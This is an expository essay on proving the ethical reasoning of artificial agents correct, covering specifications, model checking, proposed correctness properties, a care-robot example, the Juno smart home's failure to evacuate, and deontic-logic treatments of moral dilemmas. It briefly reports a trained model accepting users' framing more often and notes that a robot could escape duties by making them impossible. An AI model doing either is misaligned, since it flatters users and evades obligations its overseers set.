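# Formal correctness properties for the ethical reasoning of artificial agents

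## What does it mean to prove an agent's ethical reasoning correct?

Machine ethics is the study of ethical reasoning by computer systems. Its researchers write programs that choose between actions partly on moral grounds. For example, a robot in a care home might have to decide whether to go against a patient's wishes, or an uncrewed aircraft might have to choose where to make an emergency landing. Building such a program does not show that it reasons as it should, so some researchers want a mathematical proof, the strongest assurance computer science can offer.

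To prove ordinary software correct, a programmer states what the program must do and then proves that it does it. This works for a sorting program because everybody agrees on what a sorted list looks like. Many moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so researchers have proposed proving instead that an agent's reasoning satisfies correctness properties, which are general conditions such as consistency or stability.

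### Correct relative to what?

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, a precise statement of what it must do, against which it can be checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* illustrates this with a phone app. Customers want the app to filter out annoying calls from call centres. The developers turn that wish into a specification: keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, look up each incoming number, block the call if the number is listed and otherwise let it through.

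Suppose a programmer builds exactly this, and the customer's phone rings when a call centre dials from a number it started using that morning. The app is still correct because it did everything in its specification, though the customer can fairly complain about the specification.

The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that something is a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If a system doesn't match its specification, people correct the system, whereas if it doesn't match a description, they correct the description. Turner grants that this is an idealisation, and that people also revise specifications, for instance when they find that one doesn't capture what the users had in mind.

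Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe this as the difference between implementing the system correctly and implementing the correct system. The call-blocking app would pass verification but fail validation.

Researchers in machine ethics also use the terms verification and validation. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) applies both to models of ethical decisions under risk, using Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes. It also describes an earlier proposal for validation, an "ethical Turing test", in which someone compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with the choice an ethicist would make. This is a different activity from checking code against a list of requirements,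 and neither can replace the other.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) want to make machine-checkable ethical properties part of an AI system's development from the start. They state that a formal guarantee holds relative to the chosen specification and to a world model, meaning the system's own description of its situation and of what its actions will bring about. They also warn against mistaking a formal ethical model for a proof of "the correct ethics". "Proved ethical" therefore means that a given model of a given agent meets a given specification under stated assumptions.

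### Proof, search and testing

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification. One method is deductive proof, in which the verifier writes a logical description of the system, ψ, and a formula for the required property, φ, then uses axioms and rules of inference to prove that ψ implies φ.

Model checking replaces the derivation with a search. The verifier takes a model that contains every possible run of the system and writes the required property in a suitable logic, often a temporal one with operators such as "always" and "next". A program then searches the runs for one that breaks the property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds of the model. If the program finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample, so the developer can see step by step how the failure happened.

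A robot moves through a physical world with more states than any computer could list. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, address this by separating the part of the system that makes high-level choices from the parts that control motors and read sensors. The decision-making part mostly works with coarse facts, such as whether a reading has passed a threshold, rather than exact sensor values. The combinations of these facts are usually few enough to search.

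Fisher, Dennis and Webster verify the agent's choices rather than their effects, because nobody has an exact model of the real world. They can hope to show that an agent never picks an option it believes to be unsafe. An agent with false beliefs may still hurt someone, even though the proof about its choices remains sound.

Testing, the informal alternative to proof, means running the program and observing its behavior. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs, for a limited time. One failure shows that a program has a fault, but even a long series of passes doesn't show that it has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

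Much of current AI can be tested but not yet proved correct. Dennis and Fisher find it easier to verify systems whose ethical rules were written explicitly by a programmer than systems that learned their behaviour from data, and they think formally verifying purely learned systems may be beyond present abilities. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary internals of a large language model with current techniques. They suggest attaching guarantees to the parts around the model, such as its calls to outside tools, its memory operations and certain safety-critical decisions. Even without proof, a list of correctness properties is useful because testers also need to know what to test for.

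### Agents that weigh ethical considerations

Some machines whose behaviour matters morally do no ethical reasoning. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) sorts machines into four types, two of which matter most here.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, and the cockpit device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. Their designers considered safety and honesty, but the machines just react. An explicit ethical agent represents and weighs ethical considerations when it decides. It can take in ethically relevant information about many kinds of situation and resolve conflicts between its principles in a way that fits the facts. Moor says such agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". He adds that the difference between implicit and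 explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree.

His lowest type, the ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. His highest type, the full ethical agent, also has the features people usually attribute to one another, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are his main example of a full ethical agent.

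A cash machine's designers settle the ethical questions before it leaves the factory, so ordinary verification is enough. The verifier shows that the machine dispenses the sum requested and debits the same sum. An explicit ethical agent does its ethical reasoning at run time, in situations its designers may not have foreseen, so the verifier has to prove something about the reasoning itself. Dennis and Fisher give another reason to verify this reasoning. An explicit ethical agent, as they use the term, cannot set its own criteria of right and wrong, so the people who build or deploy it are responsible for making sure that its reasoning is ethical.

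### Five "desired theorems"

What should a verifier try to establish about such an agent? Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, answer with a list of five properties: consistency, optimality, robustness, convergence and alignment with human judgment. They regard these as the basis for proving that ethical computations are correct. (They describe their field as aiming at "full ethical agents" and cite Moor for it, but nothing in their framework calls for consciousness or free will. In Moor's terms they are after explicit ethical agents.)

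The framework has two main parts, the context and a set of ethical principles. The context, which Upreti and colleagues call "circumstantial dicta", consists of the facts that bear on the decision, such as the state of the road for a self-driving car or the condition of a patient in a hospital. The ethical principles, which they call "ethical prescripts", are moral aims or rules such as preventing harm.

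The agent assigns a probability P(c) to each contextual fact c. For each fact it also has a set of weights P(e|c), which express how much priority principle e should get if c holds. A patient in critical condition, for instance, would push up the weight on saving life. Finally there is a utility u(a|c,e), a number for how well action a does by principle e given fact c. The agent multiplies these together and adds up over every fact and every principle:

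U(a) = Σ P(c) × P(e|c) × u(a|c,e)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. All five properties are conditions on an agent built roughly this way. Upreti and colleagues state each one as a numbered theorem and suggest how to establish it.

| Their name for it | In plain words | How they suggest showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical consistency | Two nearly identical contexts lead to nearly the same priorities among ethical principles. | Bound the change in priorities by a fixed multiple of the change in context (a Lipschitz condition). |
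| Decision optimality | The agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility. | Set the choice up as a maximisation problem; check that the utilities are continuous and bounded. |
| Robustness under uncertainty | A small change in the probabilities of the contextual facts causes only a small change in the decision. | Vary the probabilities slightly, measure the effect and derive a bound on it. |
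| Convergence | As a learning agent keeps meeting the same context, the probability that it makes one particular decision there approaches 1. | Model the learning as a random process and show that its updates shrink. |
| Alignment with human judgments | The agent's decisions correlate with human decisions more strongly than a threshold fixed in advance. | Collect human decisions on the same cases and compute the correlation. |

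The five theorems are proposals. In mathematics, a theorem is a statement that has been shown to follow from stated assumptions, but Upreti and colleagues prove none of the five and do not claim to. They call them "desired theorems" and "sample theorems", and offer their proof strategies as a "roadmap".

Some of these properties can't be theorems as stated, because they make no claim that could be true or false. The entries on robustness and convergence are definitions. They say that a system is robust if it behaves in a certain way, and that a policy converges if its choices settle. Optimality is also close to a definition. It equates the optimal decision with the one that has the highest expected utility, so an agent that computes that maximum correctly satisfies it automatically.

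To test alignment with human judgments, people choose a threshold, collect human decisions, and check whether the agent meets the threshold. No one can derive the result from axioms, and the test looks more like validation than verification. Upreti and colleagues themselves describe the comparison as giving the model a measure of validation against human moral reasoning. For ethical consistency, the suggested strategy is to apply a Lipschitz condition to the agent's priorities. But this condition only states the desired property in quantitative form, so assuming it would prove nothing. One would still have to show that some actual agent satisfies it.

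All five entries on the list are probably best read as candidate specifications, where a specification is the property φ that a verifier tries to prove of a system. The list doesn't include the system. For a particular agent with known rules and a known way of learning, it makes sense to ask whether its decisions converge, and the question may well have a provable answer.

The term "ethical consistency" can also mislead. Logicians call a set of principles and judgments consistent when it contains no contradiction, but Upreti and colleagues use the term to mean that an agent's priorities should not change sharply when the context barely changes. "Stability" is a better word for that, and it fits their robustness condition as well. An agent could be stable in this sense without being logically consistent, and vice versa.

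### A care robot and a missed dose

These properties are easier to examine in an invented case. A care robot finds that a patient has refused a dose of medicine and does not want the doctor told. The robot can alert the doctor or wait. It does not know whether missing the dose is dangerous, and it puts the probability at p.

Two principles apply, preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Alerting the doctor scores 10 for preventing harm if the missed dose is dangerous and 0 if it is not. It scores −4 for autonomy in either case, because it goes against the patient's wishes. Waiting scores 0 on both principles, whether or not the dose is dangerous. These scores already include the relative importance of the two principles, so they need no separate weights.

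| | Missed dose is dangerous | Missed dose is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the doctor | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The choice depends only on the difference between the two options' scores, so waiting can score 0 even when the patient is in danger. Subtracting 10 points from waiting for the harm it allows would always lead to the same decision as adding 10 points to alerting for the harm it prevents.

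The robot would alert if it knew the dose mattered and wait if it knew the dose didn't matter. When it is uncertain, its choice depends on p. The specification consists of the scores and the rule "choose the option with the higher expected score". A verifier could prove that the robot's program follows this rule for every value of p. The proof would not show whether −4 is a fair score for overruling a patient, and a doctor and a patient might well disagree about that.

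Drechsler and Plump's specification uses ranked properties instead of the care robot's scores. They discuss a similar case, in which someone needs confidential information in an emergency. In their illustrative ranking, avoiding serious harm has priority 90, respecting autonomy 70 and privacy 40. The numbers only set the order of the properties. An action either violates a property or does not, and the choice between two actions depends on the highest-ranked property that only one of them violates.

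A verifier could prove a robot correct whether it uses the scores above or the ranking, even though the two can lead it to act differently. Suppose the chance of danger is one in ten. On the scores, alerting gains 1 point on average for preventing harm and loses 4 for autonomy, so the robot waits. Under the ranking, the robot alerts if the designers have classed waiting in such a case as a violation of the harm property, and it would also alert if the chance were one in a hundred.

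## Why aim at general properties instead of right answers?

The most direct specification for a care robot would list the right action for every situation, but for some situations nobody can say what the right action is. With a complete list, a verifier could prove that the robot always takes the listed action. Dennis and Fisher accept that, at the most abstract level, the goal is to prove that the system always does the right thing.

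### The argument from missing answers

Dennis and Fisher illustrate the difficulty with the trolley problem, introduced by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley will kill five people tied to the track unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill one. In other versions, the choice is whether to push a person into the trolley's path, or whether to kill one person and use their organs to save five. Small changes in how the case is described change what people think of it, and people don't generally agree on the answer to many versions.

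The argument for general properties then goes like this:

1. To verify a system, one needs a statement of what counts as correct output.
2. For many moral dilemmas, people do not agree on the correct output.
3. So nobody can specify the system's behaviour in those dilemmas as a list of right answers.
4. Some conditions apply to any acceptable reasoner, whatever the right answers are.
5. So the verifier should state those conditions and prove that the system meets them.

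The same method works in ordinary programming. Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1,000 radians, but knows that sin(x) always equals sin(π − x). If the program gives different values for the two, it has a fault. But a program that returns 0 for every input also passes this check.

Premise 2 claims less than it may seem to. People can disagree about a question that has an answer, so the premise doesn't show that the dilemmas have none. It also covers many cases, not all of them. Hardly anyone doubts that a house should help its occupants leave if it is on fire, and a verifier can use cases like that directly. (Some researchers fill in the disputed cases by collecting votes, which raises problems of its own.)

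Premise 4 is harder to defend, because a condition that looks neutral may belong to one ethical theory. One example is optimality, which means maximising expected utility. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues describe a smart-home controller called Juno that can reason by different ethical theories. Its Kantian reasoner only vetoes actions that use a person merely as a means to someone else's end. On a quiet evening it is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights, because neither action uses anyone in this way. The designers had to add a utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions that were not vetoed. A Kantian might well want some way to make that choice, but has no reason to accept that every acceptable reasoner maximises utility.

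A system can also decline to answer. In Drechsler and Plump's framework, if two actions violate equally many properties at every level of priority, the program reports that its ethical model doesn't rank one above the other. A person can then choose, or add a property. Drechsler and Plump argue that breaking the tie arbitrarily would give a false impression of certainty. Their properties record whether an action endangers life but not how many lives, so one death counts the same as five. If letting the trolley run counts as endangering life, the program would report the trolley problem as undecided unless another property separated the options. Many people would say that the number of deaths should matter at least somewhat.

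### A cruel robot with good properties

Even if each of the five properties that Upreti and colleagues list is essential, a reasoner might have them and still be wicked.

Suppose someone reverses the sign of every score in the care robot from the previous section. The original robot gives alerting the doctor an expected score of 10p − 4, where p is the probability that the missed dose is dangerous, and gives waiting a score of 0, so it alerts when p is above 0.4. The reversed robot gives alerting 4 − 10p, so it alerts only when p is below 0.4. It overrules the patient when the missed dose is probably harmless and keeps quiet when it is probably dangerous.

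Most of the five properties don't distinguish between the two robots. Their priorities among principles respond to the context in the same way, so any bound on one is a bound on the other. Each robot picks the action with the highest expected utility by its own scores, so both are optimal. Both change their decision at the same value of p, so they are equally robust. A learning agent rewarded by the reversed scores could settle on its decisions as reliably as one rewarded by the original scores. The reversed robot is also logically consistent, since preferring that patients come to harm is not a contradiction.

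Alignment with human judgment does separate the original robot from the reversed one. With only two options, the reversed robot always takes the one that the original rejects (ties aside), so a correlation of 0.8 with human decisions becomes −0.8. The moral content of the list of properties therefore comes from the people whose decisions set the standard and from whoever chose the utilities. The other properties are still worth proving, since an agent that lacks one may have a fault that nobody would otherwise notice. But they can't be a basis for correctness on their own unless "correct" just means having them.

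There is some evidence that this gap occurs in practice. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas. The model judged pairs of its own arguments, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. The dilemmas came from nineteenth-century novels, and a logic solver checked that in each one the agent could fulfil either duty alone but not both.

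After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous test cases, down from 14.3%. This is an improvement in a very basic kind of stability, because the order has no bearing on which option is right. But the model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, with the rate rising from 5.2% to 7.5% of cases.

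De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues studied one small model and ran each version of the training once, although two versions showed the same split. The three-point fall on fables is also modest, and the benchmark allows only one correct moral per fable. Still, the result shows that stability can improve without judgment improving. The solver did not help with judgment because it could certify that two duties conflicted but not which should take priority.

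### Letting people choose the code

If general properties don't supply the moral content, perhaps people should. The demand for provably ethical robots took this form in Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They proposed that a robot should act only when someone can prove the action "ethically permissible" in a deontic logic that people have chosen. Such a logic has operators for notions such as obligation and permission, which its users employ to formalise an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proofs of two conditions:

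1. Robots take only permissible actions.
2. Robots perform all relevant actions that are obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

This approach does not favor any ethical theory. Without a right answer to aim for, it relies on the ethical code that human overseers choose. They may even combine theories, for example by using utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and duty-based rules for mercy killing.

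Bringsjord and colleagues' worked example is set in an intensive-care ward in an imagined 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support and could end life support to obtain organs for five other people. A second robot looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The researchers consider four ethical codes for the robots. The first requires the first robot to end life support. The second also requires the other robot to delay the painkiller. The third forbids only the delay, and the fourth forbids both actions.

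They also rank the outcomes from best, where both patients are properly cared for, to worst, where both are mistreated. A theorem prover can then check, for each code, whether the best outcome follows if the robots meet their obligations. It follows only from the fourth code. The third fails because it places no obligation on the first robot, so nothing guarantees that the patient on life support survives.

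The proof depends on codes that people wrote and on their ranking of the outcomes. If the overseers had chosen the second code, the harshest, a robot that ended life support would be doing something obligatory, and a pair of robots that mistreated both patients would satisfy both general conditions. Bringsjord and colleagues say that the overseers will "hopefully" have required the fourth code.

They acknowledge that their method can't work unless people supply a code, and they recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where experts can't state the governing principles in clear English. If a code exists but the automated reasoning gives no verdict, the robot stops and consults its overseers.

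### The smart home that would not evacuate

Designers can ask stakeholders for their values and priorities, write these into the system explicitly, and have the stakeholders inspect the result and "sign off" on it. Dennis and Fisher describe the view that such a system is correct by construction, which would leave nothing to verify. They reject this view because of something that happened while they were developing a version of the Juno smart home.

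This version used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. It allows some actions with bad side effects, but doesn't allow anyone to intend the bad effect or use it as a means to the good one. Dennis and Fisher give the system's test for a permissible action as five conditions, with utilities standing for how good or bad things are:

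1. The action itself has a utility of at least 0.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
4. No consequence with negative utility causes one with positive utility.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

In their simplified example, there is a fire after dark. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. If the lights are on or it is daytime, people can see. If they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, they leave, which makes them safe. Being safe has a utility of 10, and having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity.

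With those numbers the four options come out as follows.

| Option | Are people safe? | Total utility | Why the house may not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 | The total is not above 0 |
| Lights only | No | −1 | The total is not above 0 |
| Evacuation attempt only | No, it is too dark to leave | 0 | The total is not above 0 |
| Both | Yes | 10 − 1 = 9 | A bad consequence causes the good one |

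The last row is surprising. The system counts one thing as a cause of another if both are true and the second would have been false without the first. Without the lights, people couldn't see to leave and so wouldn't be safe, which means the lights being on counts as a cause of their safety. Since the lights also have negative utility, they are a bad means to a good end, and condition 4 rules the option out. Dennis and colleagues describe Juno as doing nothing when no action is permissible.

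The example seems to have a further problem, which Dennis and Fisher do not mention. As printed, the only intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, which has a utility of −1. On a literal reading, turning on the lights therefore also fails conditions 2 and 3, regardless of what causes what.

Dennis and Fisher say that Juno's designers could not agree on a satisfactory fix, but now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to a consequence that doesn't help anybody escape. This satisfies condition 4, and also condition 2 as Dennis and Fisher word it. Condition 3 would still fail unless the designers also listed something good, such as people being able to see, as an intended consequence of turning on the lights.

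No single entry would worry a stakeholder. Electricity has a small cost, safety matters far more, people need light to find the door, and one shouldn't do evil to bring about good. Dennis and Fisher think many people would approve all of these without noticing what they imply together, and the designers missed it too. A daytime trial would not have revealed the failure either, because people can see without the lights during the day.

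A defender of sign-off could reply that the designers should have consulted people more carefully, but Dennis and Fisher argue that this isn't always possible, for instance when a system keeps learning its users' values after installation. A better reply might be that stakeholders should approve the system's behaviour as well as its rules, including its behaviour in a fire at night. This seems right, but somebody then has to work out what the system does in each case, and sign-off was supposed to make that checking unnecessary.

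### Two classes of property

Dennis and Fisher conclude that there are two classes of property to establish. The first concerns whether the programmers implemented the ethical reasoning correctly, which often means proving that the agent always picks the least unethical option according to its theory. The second concerns whether they identified the right ethical rules, which the verifier checks against particular scenarios where the right action is clear. Dennis and Fisher have proved properties of the first class for a robot that guards people from danger, and of the second for an uncrewed aircraft.

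The smart home could pass every check of the first class, because it applied the five conditions exactly as written, but it fails a check of the second class, which requires it to evacuate the house whenever there is a fire, day or night. Dennis and colleagues had already proved such a property for the utilitarian and Kantian versions of Juno: whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. This requirement doesn't depend on which theory is true, as long as defenders of both agree about what to do in a fire.

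The second class thus uses right answers in the cases where people have them. It complements the general properties, which apply everywhere, but which a cruel robot could still satisfy. However, it checks the rules only in the scenarios somebody thought to include, and those don't include the disputed dilemmas that started the argument.

### Correct by which standard?

"Correct" can refer to at least four standards, which give different verdicts on the smart home.

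| Standard | What one compares the agent's action with | Verdict on staying put in the fire |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen ethical theory | What the theory, as encoded, permits | Correct |
| Stakeholders' values | What the people responsible for or affected by the system want from it | Wrong |
| People's judgments | What a specified group says about the same case | Almost certainly wrong |
| Moral truth | What is in fact right | Wrong, if there is such a truth and it resembles common sense |

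The first standard is the easiest to use in a proof, because a theory can be written out in full, but an encoding can misstate the theory. A Catholic theologian would probably deny that double effect forbids switching on a light to escape a fire, and would say that the programmers had encoded the doctrine badly. Faithful encodings of different theories can also disagree, even though each is correct by its own theory. The utilitarian version of Juno turns on the games console to quiet noisy children so that a parent can watch television. The Kantian version refuses, because this uses the children for an end that does them no good, though it agrees if the parent wants quiet to wrap the children's presents.

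Stakeholders' values can also differ from people's judgments. Stakeholders say what they want from a particular system, perhaps as general priorities, whereas a survey or an ethical Turing test collects judgments about cases, possibly from people who will never use the system. Both standards depend on whom the designers ask. Dennis and colleagues raise this point about their own work and say that who is left out matters even more.

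Whether there is a moral truth for an agent to match is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note the lack of consensus on the nature of morality and set the matter aside to work on practical problems. Upreti and colleagues ask whether AI systems should follow universal or culturally specific principles, and do not settle the question. An engineer can reasonably leave such questions open, but what a proof of ethical correctness could show depends partly on the answers.

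Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They can accept a proof relative to a moral theory as showing that the agent acts rightly if the theory is true. For a realist, stakeholders' values and popular judgments are at best evidence of the truth, and everyone consulted might be mistaken. Realists have good reason to demand logical consistency, since contradictory claims can't both be true, but less reason to demand convergence, because an agent that settles on a wrong answer may be worse than one still revising its answers.

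Anti-realists deny that such independent moral truths exist. Some think moral statements express attitudes, and others think people use them to try to state facts and always fail. On either view, the fourth standard doesn't exist, so a proof can't fall short of it. People can still decide to hold a machine to the other three. Anti-realists can also condemn the reversed care robot by their own values, but they can't say that its designers have made a mistake about an independent moral fact.

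Constructivists hold that moral claims can be true, but only because they result from a suitable procedure, such as agreement among people who reason under fair conditions. (Some philosophers count this as a kind of anti-realism.) This position probably gives the most support to aiming at general properties, since a feature of the reasoning can be part of what makes a conclusion correct. But the procedures constructivists describe usually require more than orderly reasoning. Participants may have to know the relevant facts, or everyone's interests may have to count, and a reasoner could have all five properties without meeting either requirement. Sign-off is closer to what constructivists have in mind because it involves actual agreement, but few of them would count the signature of someone who had not realised that the house would stay shut in a fire.

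## When are ethical principles and judgments consistent with one another?

Ethical principles and judgments are logically consistent if they do not contradict one another. People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that nobody should both assert and deny the same thing. But moral duties sometimes conflict, and philosophers disagree about whether accepting two conflicting duties is a contradiction. Anyone who wants to prove that an agent's principles are consistent has to decide whether it is.

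### How a dilemma becomes a contradiction

Suppose two patients need the same doctor at the same moment. She ought to save each of them, but she can't save both. These two obligations don't by themselves contradict each other, since "she ought to save the first" doesn't deny "she ought to save the second". Deriving a contradiction requires two further principles.

Deontic logicians write OA for "it ought to be that A". Here A stands for the doctor saving the first patient and B for her saving the second. The philosopher Bernard Williams sets out the argument in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", reprinted in *Problems of the Self*. Applied to the doctor's case, it runs as follows.

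| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | The doctor's duty to the first patient |
| 2 | OB | Her duty to the second patient |
| 3 | She cannot do both A and B | The facts |
| 4 | O(A and B) | Lines 1 and 2, if obligations combine |
| 5 | Not O(A and B) | Line 3, if "ought" implies "can" |

Line 4 relies on what Williams calls the agglomeration principle: if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both. Line 5 follows from the contrapositive of "ought implies can". Because the doctor can't do both, it is not the case that she ought to do both, which contradicts line 4. The contradiction depends on both principles, so, as Fives (2024) explains, philosophers who use "ought implies can" to rule out moral conflicts must also assume agglomeration.

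Some dilemmas look contradictory from the start. In Greek myth, a goddess holds up Agamemnon's fleet on its way to Troy, and he can satisfy her only by sacrificing his daughter. As a commander he ought to kill his daughter, and as a father he ought not to. Williams thinks this description hides the source of the conflict. Agamemnon has a duty to further the expedition and a duty not to kill his daughter, and in most circumstances he could fulfil both. As in the doctor's case, a fact about the world prevents him from doing so now.

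Nobody disputes the facts in line 3, so escaping the contradiction requires giving up agglomeration, "ought implies can" or one of the obligations.

### Giving up one of the obligations

Some philosophers deny that the doctor has both duties. W. D. Ross held that people in her position have two prima facie obligations, of which at most one is an actual obligation. R. M. Hare held that people should revise the principles that produce a conflict. The doctor might replace "save every patient" with "save as many patients as you can". On either view, line 1 or line 2 is false.

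*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) counts a situation as a genuine dilemma only if the person does something wrong whatever she chooses. Choosing which of several equally needy people to help isn't a genuine dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on one's help, because failing to give someone a benefit isn't always wrong. By this standard, the doctor faces a dilemma only if she owes each patient treatment, perhaps because both are already in her care.

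Williams objects that these views can't account for regret. When someone finds that two of her factual beliefs conflict, at least one of them tends to weaken, and once she decides which is true she no longer holds the other. But a person who satisfies one of two conflicting desires may go on wanting the other thing, or regret having missed it. Williams argues that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. Someone who breaks a promise to act for the best may still regret breaking it and try to make it up to the other person. If she had simply been wrong to think she had a duty to keep the promise, she should only feel relieved to be rid of it.

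Williams's extreme case is Agamemnon, who killed his daughter. Williams thinks only a "glib moralist" would call Agamemnon irrational for lying awake afterwards, even if he had good reasons for what he did. Williams also objects that, on Hare's view, a person who has revised her principles should be able to face the same situation again without conflict. But people sometimes learn from a dilemma to stay out of such situations, because both duties apply there.

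Defenders of Ross or Hare can reply that regretting an action doesn't show it was wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* holds that a person might owe somebody an apology even though she did the right thing. This seems a fair reply, though its defenders still have to explain what the apology is for.

### Giving up a principle

Williams keeps both obligations and drops agglomeration. He points out that someone who recognises a dilemma thinks she ought to do each of two things, but not that she ought to do both. "Can" and "want" work the same way. The doctor can save either patient but not both, and Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams claims only that agglomeration isn't self-evident, and that people should feel free to abandon it if doing so gives them a more realistic picture of moral thought.

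But people need agglomeration for ordinary reasoning. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows an example from the logician John Horty. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight, so he obviously ought to perform alternative service. In standard deontic logic, the proof needs agglomeration for its first step, which combines the two obligations into one, "fight or serve, and don't fight". The obligation to serve is then derived from this combined obligation.

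Beirlaen therefore proposes restricting the principle: if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, and can do both, she ought to do both. Smith can obey the law without fighting, so his two obligations combine. Someone who has promised to be at the gym at seven and at a distant airport at ten can also conclude that she ought to do both. If both appointments are at seven, her obligations don't combine and no contradiction follows.

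The remaining option is to deny that "ought" implies "can". Beirlaen, who defends the principle, reports an objection by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. People can say "Jones ought to jump over the moon", and if "ought" implied "can", it would follow that Jones can. The objection is weak because saying that Jones ought to do this doesn't make it true.

A better objection is that the principle seems to make duties too easy to escape. Once the doctor saves the first patient, she can no longer save the second, so she no longer ought to. Williams notes that, at first glance, this excuses her whichever patient she saves. By the same reasoning, a man who has promised to meet a friend for dinner could escape his duty by boarding a flight that afternoon. A defender of the principle would probably say that the man did wrong when he boarded the flight, even though he had no duty left by dinner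 time. This matters for machines because a robot that checks only its current duties could remove them by making them impossible to fulfil.

### Rules that could all be obeyed

Ruth Barcan Marcus's "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) asks what it takes for a set of rules to be consistent. Greenspan (1983) reads Marcus as claiming that moral dilemmas are real, and uses the example of a doctor who must choose which patient to save. On this reading, the doctor has a duty under her moral code to save each patient, and isn't merely unsure which one to save.

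Marcus nevertheless denied that the code is inconsistent. On her definition, rules are consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. The rule to save each patient is consistent, because in some possible world no two patients ever need the same doctor at once. Williams describes a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also that he ought to go foxhunting. This man's principles would be inconsistent on Marcus's definition, because no change in the facts would let him obey both.

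Marcus's definition applies to rules, whereas the derivation above concerns the judgments that rules produce in a particular case. A set of rules could meet her definition and still lead the doctor to lines 4 and 5. Someone who accepts the definition and thinks dilemmas are real must therefore still limit agglomeration or "ought implies can".

These philosophers were writing about people, but their views imply different checks on a machine. Suppose a care robot has one rule to tell the doctor whenever a patient refuses a dose, and another to keep secret whatever a patient asks it to. A patient then refuses a dose and asks the robot not to tell anyone.

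| View | What a verifier would check | Does the robot pass? |
|---|---|---|
| At most one duty is real (Ross, Hare) | In every situation the robot could meet, it can fulfil all its actual duties together. | No. The designers must add an exception or a way of weighing the rules. |
| Duties don't always combine (Williams) | The robot never infers a duty to do both things, and still responds to the duty it doesn't act on. | It depends on how the robot reasons and what it does afterwards. |
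| Duties combine when the agent can fulfil both (Beirlaen) | The robot combines its duties in exactly those cases. | It depends on how the robot reasons. |
| Rules must be jointly obeyable in some possible world (Marcus) | At least one possible world lets the robot obey both rules throughout. | Yes. There could be a world where no patient who refuses a dose asks for secrecy. |

Marcus's test is easy to pass and doesn't show what the robot should do for this patient. It is still worth running, because if the rules fail it, the robot can't follow them all in any setting. But a hospital would also want to know which conflicts the robot could face on its wards and what it would do in each.

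### Why one contradiction is enough

In classical logic, anything at all follows from a contradiction. Suppose the care robot's rules imply both that it ought to tell the doctor and that it is not the case that it ought to. The robot could then reason like this:

1. I ought to tell the doctor.
2. So either I ought to tell the doctor or I ought to lock the ward.
3. It is not the case that I ought to tell the doctor.
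4. So I ought to lock the ward.

Line 2 follows because an "or" statement is true if either half is. Line 4 follows because one half of that statement is false, so the other half must be true. The same steps would prove any other statement in place of locking the ward, including "this robot never harms a patient". If the logical description of an agent contains a contradiction, a verifier can therefore "prove" that the agent has every property on the list. It makes sense to check the description for consistency before trusting any other proof about it.

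"I ought to" and "I ought not to" don't contradict each other as directly as "I ought to" and "it is not the case that I ought to", but they can cause similar trouble, even under Beirlaen's restricted rule. Suppose Agamemnon ought to kill his daughter and also ought not to. In standard deontic logic, if he ought to do something, he ought to do whatever it logically implies, so he ought to kill his daughter or sink his fleet. He can meet both this obligation and the obligation not to kill her by sparing her and sinking the fleet, so the two combine and imply that he ought to sink the fleet.

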